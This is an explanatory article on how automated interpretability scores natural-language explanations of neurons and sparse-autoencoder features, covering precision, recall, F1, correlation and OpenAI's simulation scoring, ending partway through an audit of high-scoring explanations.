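# Precision and recall in scoring natural language explanations of neurons

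## How neurons are explained in words and why the explanations are scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts of another do. The description is usually a phrase or sentence about the texts that activate a part, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s" (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). A language model can write a plausible description for almost any set of texts, so researchers also score each description by testing how well it predicts where the part is active in texts that the describing model was not given.

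### Neurons and activations

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (also known as an MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. The neurons sit in the feed-forward part. In the plainest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and puts the result through a fixed function:

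a = f(w · x)

Here x is the token's vector, w is the neuron's weights, which are fixed during training, and f is a simple curve, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that token. It sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed vector to what the model passes on. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. Many newer models have a more elaborate neuron whose activation can also be strongly negative. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

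Because attention has already mixed in the earlier tokens, the same word can produce a high activation in one sentence and none in another.

### Neurons with several unrelated triggers

The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to read the texts on which it fires, but these often have little in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) points out that polysemanticity makes neurons hard to explain concisely.

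Researchers usually attribute a neuron's response to several concepts to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from most texts, so two concepts that share neurons seldom interfere with each other.

Bricken and colleagues also show that a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Their example is a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token after A with certainty, but after the other three kinds of text it can only give their three tokens equal probability. The average loss is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two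 tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that fires on both because the loss is lower.

### Sparse autoencoders

The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the model's internal vector as a sum of a few items from a very large set:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and each f(x) is the amount of that direction present in x. The items are the SAE's features, and f(x) is a feature's activation on the token. In training, Bricken and colleagues penalise the error in the rebuilt vector and the total amount of activity. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, impose sparsity directly by keeping the k largest activations on each token and setting the rest to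 zero.

Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and into as many as 131,072 in others. One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron in the layer responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

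A neuron and an SAE feature each produce one number per token, so the same explanation methods apply to both. Here, "unit" means either one.

Researchers again disagree about whether interpretability needs SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for analysis as SAE features. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements on 23 open models. In the four families of conventional (dense) models tested, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them. That number rises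 about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest.

Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the concepts that make a neuron fire or the concepts it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". Its output is simple to describe, but a one-sentence description of its inputs has to cover two unrelated subjects, and the existing automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

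### From a corpus to a score

Suppose a hypothetical SAE feature fires on the word "pitch" when the word means the height of a musical note, but not when it refers to a football pitch, a sales pitch or the pitch of a roof. The researcher does not know this at the start.

The researcher first runs the model over a corpus and records the feature's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens, split into sequences of 256. Even with this much text, in an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired.

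From this record the researcher picks some passages on which the feature fired. For the invented unit, these might include one about a violin slipping below pitch and one about a singer with perfect pitch. A language model called the explainer reads the passages and writes a sentence about what they share. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and the activation strengths listed after each passage. Explanations based only on the passages with the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed many weaker firings, while some of those based on the whole range of activations were too broad to be informative.

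The scorer, a language model, then receives the explanation and a fresh set of passages, without the activations, and predicts where the feature fires. Depending on the method, it may predict the activation strength for every token (simulation), predict whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage (detection), or judge whether the feature fires on the tokens marked in a passage (fuzzing). The explanation's score measures how closely these predictions match the recorded activations.

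*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses precautions that have become normal. It draws the passages for explaining and the passages for testing from separate articles, with about 500,000 tokens for each. The basic test for each feature uses up to 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random ones on which it does not. Two language models from different developers each write explanations and test the other's.

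A low score may mean that the explanation is bad or that the scorer is too weak to apply a good one. Paulo and colleagues got lower scores when they used a smaller scorer. A low score may also mean that no short description of the inputs would fit. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. A high score is also limited, because it concerns only when a unit fires. In introducing its 2023 work on explaining neurons, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and an accurate description of when it fires would not show which.

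### Why scoring is automatic and what the scores are for

Researchers used to inspect neurons by hand. That changed in 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). SAEs have since given researchers far more to explain. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* splits the Gemma model into millions of features, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 130 years to look at all 16 million once.

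Language models can write explanations cheaply. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Testing explanations costs more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimated that explaining a million features would cost $200. By their figures, testing those explanations by detection, on 100 passages each, would cost almost $5,900. Each extra test passage adds to the cost, so most published scores are based on a small number of passages per unit.

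The simplest use of a score is to make a catalogue of features usable by filtering out those whose explanations fail. The filter can be a judgement as well as a number. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model judge each explanation against examples of the feature firing, and instructs it to be conservative about vague wording such as "things" or "important words".

Researchers also use scores to compare explainers. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both scored close to a human's. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to explain its own internals generally does better than a different model fine-tuned to explain them. Developers can also train or tune an explainer to raise its score, but the explainer then learns any faults in the score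 too.

Researchers average the same scores over many units to compare SAEs with one another or with neurons. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) rates each family of SAEs on 1,000 explanations, testing each explanation on four passages where the feature is active and four where it is not. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features score significantly higher than neurons, and larger SAEs score higher than smaller ones.

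The most ambitious use of these scores is as evidence that a model can be understood. In 2023, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored badly and that a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation scoring at least 0.8. Tigges and colleagues now argue that neurons are interpretable, partly because a judge model, given a neuron's description, can distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The two results come from different models and tests, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

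All of these uses assume that a high score means an accurate explanation. But an explanation can cover every text on which a unit fires and still be wrong about most of the texts it covers. Suppose the explainer describes the invented unit as firing on "the word 'pitch'", and the corpus has 1,000 passages with that word, 150 of them about music. The explanation covers all 150 passages on which the unit fires, so its recall is perfect, but it also covers 850 on which the unit is silent, so its precision is only 15%. A test on 50 firing passages and 50 random ones would barely penalize this error, because random passages almost never contain "pitch" and the scorer would get nearly all 100 right. The same error occurs with real units. Leo Gao, one of Bills's co-authors, found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and an explanation that named every "stop" earned a high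 score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read each GPT-4 explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all and only the texts that fit it, and found high error rates even among the explanations with the most confident scores. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because their features become rarer and more specific while broad explanations stay just as easy to write.

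## What precision and recall mean for an explanation

EleutherAI treats an explanation as a classifier that predicts, for each text, whether a unit fires. The prediction is yes if the explanation covers the text and no otherwise. EleutherAI then checks how often these predictions match the unit's actual firing.

### Four outcomes and three formulas

Every text falls into one of four cells:

| | Unit fires | Unit is silent |
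|---|---|---|
| Explanation covers the text | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Explanation does not cover the text | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives real examples of false positives and false negatives. GPT-4 explained one neuron as firing on "days of the week". The neuron fires in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, which is a true positive. But it does not fire in a sentence about Thursday (a false positive), and it fires in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that mentions no day of the week (a false negative).

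Recall is the share of the firing texts that the explanation covers. Precision is the share of the covered texts on which the unit fires.

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision and recall are each easy to maximise alone. The explanation "any text" has perfect recall, and its precision is the unit's firing rate. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) notes that, in general, a classifier that labels every input positive has high recall. An explanation that quotes a single activating sentence has perfect precision and almost no recall.

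Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. For the invented feature that fires on musical pitch, the explanation "the word 'pitch'" had full recall but only 15% precision. Their ordinary average is 0.58, but F1 is 0.26.

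*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the two errors with a neuron in an image model that fires only on pets. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three. The table gives the recall and precision of four explanations, and the F1 score calculated from them.

| Explanation | Pictures covered | Recall | Precision | F1 |
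|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
| pet | 3 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 6 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall alone cannot distinguish the explanation "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and precision alone cannot distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most explanation failures in practice are closely connected to one of these two errors. They used this example to motivate tests of 18 evaluation metrics, many of which failed to detect one error or the other.

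The 50% precision of "animal" depends on which pictures are used. With three pets and 97 other animals, its precision would be 3%, and its recall would still be 100%.

### How the terms change places between papers

The formulas above treat the unit's firing as the truth and the explanation as the prediction, which suits someone who wants to predict the unit. Someone who wants to use the unit as a detector, for instance to flag harmful requests, would instead treat the presence of the concept as the truth and the unit's firing as the prediction. True positives and true negatives stay the same, but false positives and false negatives swap, so precision and recall also swap and F1 doesn't change. As a detector of animals, the pets neuron has perfect precision, because it fires only on animals, and 50% recall, because it misses half of them.

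Studies differ on whether they treat the description or the unit's firing as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that Zhou and colleagues, in a 2015 study of vision networks, showed people the images that activated a unit most and counted how many fitted the description. Zhou and colleagues called the result precision, but it is recall if the unit's firing is treated as the truth.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses another pair of terms, specificity and sensitivity, for SAE features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Specificity is how reliably the relevant concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the feature activates on text that matches the proposed interpretation.

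| Question | Term here | Term if the unit is the detector | Anthropic's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the unit fires, does the explanation cover the text? | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
| When the explanation covers a text, does the unit fire? | Precision | Recall | Sensitivity |

In medical statistics, sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of true negatives among all negatives. Anthropic's "sensitivity" matches the medical term if the unit is treated as the test, but its "specificity" doesn't match whether the unit or the explanation is treated as the test.

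To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked features, on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations all fitted the interpretations well, which is evidence of high recall. They reported that sensitivity was harder to measure and offered only a basic check, which showed that their Golden Gate Bridge feature fires strongly on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

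Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) later measured something close to Anthropic's sensitivity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, but without using an explanation of the feature. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets on which a feature fires, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. The result is roughly the precision of an explanation exact enough to produce only texts like the examples. Of 1,347 features whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

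The failures do not seem to come from poorly generated texts. Human raters who did not know which texts had activated a feature judged 79% of those that had not, and 83% of those that had, to be indistinguishable from its activating examples. Low precision can therefore come from the unit as well as from the explanation. Some features fire on only part of what looks to a reader like a single concept, and a short description may not be able to specify that part. The study excluded features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens, so it does not show how common the problem is among the rarest features.

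### Why precision depends on the firing rate

Recall concerns only the texts on which the unit fires, so adding silent texts to a test does not change it. Precision does change. Let π be the unit's firing rate, r the explanation's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the share of silent texts that it wrongly covers:

f = FP / (FP + TN)

Out of N texts, the unit fires on πN, and the explanation covers rπN of those. The unit is silent on the other (1 − π)N, and the explanation wrongly covers f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the number of correctly covered texts divided by the number of all covered texts. N cancels, which leaves:

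precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a unit fires on one in 10,000 ordinary texts, and its explanation has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The table applies these rates to a million texts, first with the unit firing on half of them and then with it firing on one in 10,000.

| | Half-and-half test set | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which the unit fires | 500,000 | 100 |
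| Of these, covered by the explanation | 450,000 | 90 |
| Texts on which the unit is silent | 500,000 | 999,900 |
| Of these, covered by the explanation | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |

Both columns use the same explanation, unit and scorer. On ordinary text, the explanation is wrong about more than 99% of the texts it covers, because even 1% of the silent texts is far more than the 90 it covers correctly.

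To reach even 50% precision on ordinary text, an explanation would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 11,000. A small test cannot distinguish that rate from one in 100. On 50 passages where the neuron is silent, an explanation with a false-alarm rate of one in 100 would produce no false alarms about 60% of the time, and would then appear to have perfect precision.

If the firing texts and the silent texts are each a random sample of their kind, a researcher can still estimate r and f from a half-and-half test, then put them into the formula with the true firing rate. An error in the estimate of f will make the result inaccurate too.

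The firing rate depends on what counts as one text. A unit that fires on one in 10,000 tokens fires in about one in 310 passages of 32 tokens, if no passage contains more than one firing. Precision measured on tokens is therefore not comparable to precision measured on passages.

### Correlation and the square root of precision times recall

Many studies report a correlation between predicted and actual activations instead of F1. When both are yes/no variables, the usual (Pearson) correlation becomes:

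correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Statisticians know this as the phi coefficient, and machine-learning researchers as the Matthews correlation coefficient. For a unit that fires rarely, the true negatives vastly outnumber everything else unless the explanation is extremely broad. Dividing the top and the bottom by TN leaves TP − FP × FN/TN on top, which is close to TP. On the bottom, the last two factors become 1 + FP/TN and 1 + FN/TN, which are both close to 1. So:

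correlation ≈ TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)) = √(precision × recall)

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that the two quantities become equal as the number of true negatives grows without limit, and a later version adds a proof checked in Lean. Ecologists had noticed the relation earlier when comparing where two species live. They did not want a comparison of two meadow flowers to change when someone added swamps and city sites where neither grows.

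In the ordinary-text column above, the square root of precision times recall (0.0089 × 0.9) is 0.090, and the exact correlation is 0.089. On the half-and-half test set, where true negatives do not dominate, the correlation is 0.89, ten times as high, although only the choice of test texts has changed.

In simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, the approximation held best for units that fire rarely. They began with units that matched a concept exactly, then doubled the number of texts that the explanation covered by adding random ones. Recall stayed at 100% and precision fell to 50%. For units firing on one text in 1,000 or one in 10,000, the correlation dropped from 1 to about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. It dropped to 0.67 for units firing on one text in ten, and almost to zero for units firing on about half of all texts, because the doubled explanation covered nearly every text.

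The square root makes the correlation rather lenient. An explanation with full recall and only 25% precision still gets 0.5. So does one with 25% recall and full precision, or one with 50% of each, so the correlation alone is not enough to tell whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow.

### Why precision costs more to measure

To measure recall, a researcher needs texts on which the unit fires. Running the model over a corpus finds these texts for every unit at once, before anyone has written an explanation. A person or a scorer then reads a sample of them and judges whether the explanation covers each one. Recall does not depend on what the explanation implies about texts on which the unit does not fire. It therefore takes less work to measure than precision, which Oikarinen and colleagues name as one of the main reasons existing evaluations with human raters measure only recall.

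Measuring precision requires texts that the explanation covers. The record of activations doesn't identify them, so a scorer has to find them by reading ordinary text and checking it against the explanation. The explanation in the worked example covers about 1% of ordinary text, so finding 100 covered texts would mean reading roughly 10,000. A perfect explanation of the same unit would cover only one text in 10,000, so finding 100 would mean reading about a million. Better explanations of a rare unit therefore take more reading to confirm. The scorer must also repeat this reading for every new explanation, whereas one run of the model records activations for all the units.

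A keyword search can find matching texts for some explanations, such as the word "pitch", but not for others, such as sarcasm. A language model can instead write texts that fit the explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses generated texts for precision and existing text for recall. But Templeton and colleagues blame their difficulty with sensitivity on how hard it is to generate text about a concept without bias. A model may favour typical sentences about the concept, and the unit may respond differently to the odd and incidental mentions often found in ordinary text.

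### Units with several triggers and units that depend on context

Bricken and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron that responds to four unrelated kinds of text, one of which is Korean. Suppose it fired on every text of each kind, and equally often on all four. The explanation "Korean text" would have perfect precision and 25% recall, for an F1 of 0.4. A vague explanation such as "text in a particular format or language" would raise recall but sharply lower precision. An explanation that joined all four kinds with "or" would score perfectly on both. High precision and recall therefore show that an explanation is accurate, but not that the neuron represents a single concept.

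A unit that depends on context causes the opposite error. Oikarinen and colleagues note that the explanation "bird" is too broad for a neuron that fires on flying birds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. An existing method had explained it as firing on third-person singular verbs. "Hates" is such a verb, so the explanation covers the texts that activate the feature and appears to have excellent recall. But sample texts written to fit the explanation did not activate it. The same study describes a feature for the programming language Dart that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature either.

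An explanation can also be too broad and too narrow at once. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on a misspelled variable name in computer code. "Spelling mistakes" would be a natural guess, but it is too broad, because the feature did not fire when they tried a misspelling in ordinary English, and too narrow, because it did fire on code that divides by zero. They settled on a broad variety of errors in code as the explanation. Reading only the texts on which the feature fired would have shown that the guess was too narrow, but not that it was too broad.

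Shortening a test text can remove the context that made the unit fire, which turns a true positive into a false positive. Tian and colleagues found that many features do not fire on shortened versions of their own activating texts, and kept only the features that still fired on at least 90% of the shortened texts.

### Weak activations and the choice of threshold

The two-by-two table records whether a unit fires, but a unit outputs a number, so someone has to decide how large an activation counts as firing. The simplest rule is to count any activation above zero. Oikarinen and colleagues instead count a fixed share of the highest activations, such as the top 5%, and choose the share by trying several values on a small set of neurons. They say it is hard to find one share that works well for all neurons. If a feature is active on one text in 10,000, the top 5% of 10,000 texts would include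 almost 500 on which its activation is zero.

The decision matters because weak activations often have different causes from strong ones. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. Imagine a corpus in which 1,000 texts mention the bridge. The feature is active on 2,000 texts, of which 950 mention it, and strongly active on 600, all of which mention it. The explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge" then gets these scores:

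| What counts as firing | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation | 47.5% | 95% | 0.63 |
| Strong activations only | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |

Raising the threshold removes texts from the firing set but leaves the covered set unchanged, so precision can only fall or stay the same. Recall usually rises, because the activations that the explanation misses tend to be weak. A study that measured recall on strong activations and precision on any activation would report 100% recall and 95% precision here, though no single threshold gives both.

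Whether to ignore weak activations depends on why they occur. Templeton and colleagues expect that very weak activations are not especially meaningful, and note that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also observed that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. But they say one possible cause of weak, off-topic activations is that the interpretation is slightly wrong, and that this error shows more clearly at low activations. If that is the cause, ignoring activations below a high threshold hides the error.

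Any threshold also discards differences in activation strength. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 80 artificial features, each with a high, a middle and a zero level of activation. Each feature has two explanations, a correct one and one that reverses the high and middle levels. Both give the same yes/no answers on every text, so they have identical precision and recall. Ranking the correct explanation first counts as 1, and a tie counts as 0.5. On this scale, the study's own scoring rule, DAME, scored 0.42 higher than yes/no detection.

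### A change of corpus

Precision and recall also depend on the text used to measure them, even when the feature and the explanation stay the same. "The word 'pitch'" might be an almost perfectly precise explanation of the musical feature in a collection of music reviews, but its precision would be close to zero in football reports.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading a single corpus can be. BERT is an early Google language model that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in its final layer as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten from each collection that activated a neuron most. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. On a set of Wikipedia passages, its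 top sentences described historical events and began with dates. On novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Neuron 221 was typical, since the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences therefore did not show that the neuron was special.

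Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one collection to the next. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the top ten sentences tend to share a theme whatever the direction. People also sometimes see patterns that are not there. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

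In terms of recall, the explanation "questions about the meaning of songs" covers the top Quora sentences for neuron 221 but none of those quoted from Wikipedia or the novels. Oikarinen and colleagues think the illusion also arises because reading only the top sentences measures recall but not precision. Checking whether other questions about songs in the Quora collection also activated the neuron would have partly tested precision, but it could not have shown how the neuron responds to kinds of text that Quora does not contain.

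## Simulation scores and the credit they give to broad explanations

OpenAI scored its 2023 explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons by simulation, which means using an explanation to predict a neuron's activation on each token. Several later methods build on this procedure. Some broad explanations score too high, mostly because of which texts OpenAI tested them on.

### How OpenAI produced a score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI generated the explanations. OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, it gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations. The prompt listed each token next to its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. It also included worked examples from other neurons, and averaged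 2,338 tokens in total. GPT-4 replied with a short description.

All five excerpts activate the neuron strongly. If a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", every excerpt contains one of those words before "stop", and nothing in the prompt shows that the neuron does not fire on "stop" in other contexts.

To score the description, OpenAI gave it to GPT-4 again, with new excerpts and no activations. The prompt said that most activations would be 0. Having GPT-4 write out a number for each token would have been slow, so OpenAI put the word "unknown" in each place where a number belonged. It then read off the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the numbers 0 to 10 at each of those places. This gave predictions for a whole excerpt in one pass:

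predicted activation = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k), for k = 0, 1, …, 10

Here p(k) is the probability of the number k. Dividing by the total excludes any probability that GPT-4 gave to words other than these numbers. If GPT-4 gives 0 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 10 a probability of 0.1, the prediction is 3.4.

The 0 to 10 scale is arbitrary, because 10 stands for a neuron's strongest activation whatever its actual size. Calibration converts the predictions to the neuron's own units, for example by multiplying them all by a constant. This matters for measuring the size of the errors, but not for OpenAI's main score, the Pearson correlation:

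r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

In this formula, sᵢ is the predicted activation on token i, aᵢ is the actual activation, and s̄ and ā are their averages. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged. OpenAI calculated r once over the tokens of all the test excerpts together, so the score combines how well the predictions tell excerpts apart with how well they find the right tokens within each excerpt.

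*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a more direct test that OpenAI also tried, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the predictions did no better than the neuron's average activation. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute. OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute, and checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

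### Why half the test texts are the neuron's strongest

Correlation is undefined if the neuron doesn't fire on any test token. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 10,000. Ten random excerpts contain 640 tokens, and there is a 94% chance that the neuron fires on none of them. To get five firings on average, OpenAI would have needed about 780 excerpts, with a GPT-4 prediction for each of their 50,000 tokens. The score would still have varied widely between samples, because it would have depended on about five tokens.

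OpenAI's solution was top-and-random sampling, which tested each explanation on ten excerpts, five from among those that activated the neuron most and five drawn at random. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for this choice. Many neurons are polysemantic, so there may be no simple explanation that fits their behaviour on random text. Including the strongest excerpts let OpenAI test its method as if someone had already solved the problem of polysemanticity.

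The average score was still only about 0.15. OpenAI also searched one layer for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. These averaged 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's individual neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that explanations captured more than half of the variance (a correlation above about 0.71) for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons. The variance was measured on the test excerpts, where strong activations are far more common than in ordinary text.

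OpenAI said that an explanation scoring at least 0.8 accounted, according to GPT-4, for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", a narrower claim than accounting for all its behaviour. It also warned that explanations with high scores might fail on texts unlike those in the test, and that the procedure needed a lot of computing power. Its paper credits Leo Gao with first noticing that explanations were overly broad. One remedy OpenAI tried was to have GPT-4 suggest counterexamples, then revise the explanation after checking how the neuron responded to them.

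### The "stop" example

Suppose that one token in 10,000 is "stop" and one in ten is a verb. Suppose also that a feature fires on one "stop" in ten, always after "don't" or "can't" and always with the same strength. Three of the five strongest excerpts contain "don't stop" and two contain "can't stop". In ordinary text, too, 60% of the firings follow "don't". The random excerpts contain no "stop". The table shows the scores of four explanations if the simulator applies each one perfectly.

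| Explanation | Score on the ten excerpts | Correlation on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| the word "stop" | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| verbs | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The explanation "the word 'stop'" gets a perfect score because it makes no mistakes on these excerpts. On ordinary text its recall is still 100%, but its precision is only 10%, and the square root of 0.1 is 0.32. The explanation that leaves out "can't" is much closer to the truth, yet it gets a lower score because it is wrong on two of the excerpts.

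A different random sample would probably not help. Five random excerpts have only about a 3% chance of containing any "stop". If they contained one on which the feature did not activate, the score would fall only to 0.91. Lowering the score to its value on ordinary text would take about 45 such false positives in the ten excerpts.

The random excerpts lower the scores of some broad explanations. "Verbs" scores badly because every excerpt contains verbs on which the feature does not activate. An explanation that is too broad but still describes something rare avoids this penalty, because few random excerpts contain what it describes. EleutherAI calls simulation "biased toward recall" for this reason, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that top-and-random sampling makes correlation largely insensitive to how broad an explanation is.

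### Why more specific features make the problem worse

The example shows why Gao and colleagues expect this failure to worsen as SAEs grow. The correlation on ordinary text is roughly the square root of the share of "stop"s on which the feature fires. If a larger SAE had a feature that fired on one "stop" in 100 instead of one in ten, the correlation for "the word 'stop'" would drop from 0.32 to 0.10. The score on the ten excerpts would stay at 1.0, because the strongest excerpts would still all contain "stop" and the random ones would almost never contain it.

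This assumes that the explainer keeps writing the broad explanation, but it might instead write a narrower one, because "don't" comes before "stop" in every excerpt. Gao and colleagues give one example and a plausible reason, but they do not measure how inflated simulation scores become as SAEs grow.

More random text would eventually expose the error, but slowly. In the original example, collecting 50 instances of "stop" on which the feature does not activate would take about 560,000 tokens of ordinary text. Gao and colleagues say that precision is extremely expensive to evaluate when GPT-4 is the simulator.

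### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations on texts chosen to reveal both kinds of error. Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from those whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, more than the roughly 1,000 in OpenAI's announcement.

For each explanation they built two sets of sentences:

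- To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one.
- To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether each phrase fitted the explanation.

They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 judges poorly because it works with tokens instead of letters. They therefore used a program to check explanations about spelling. They also removed incorrect and ambiguous sentences.

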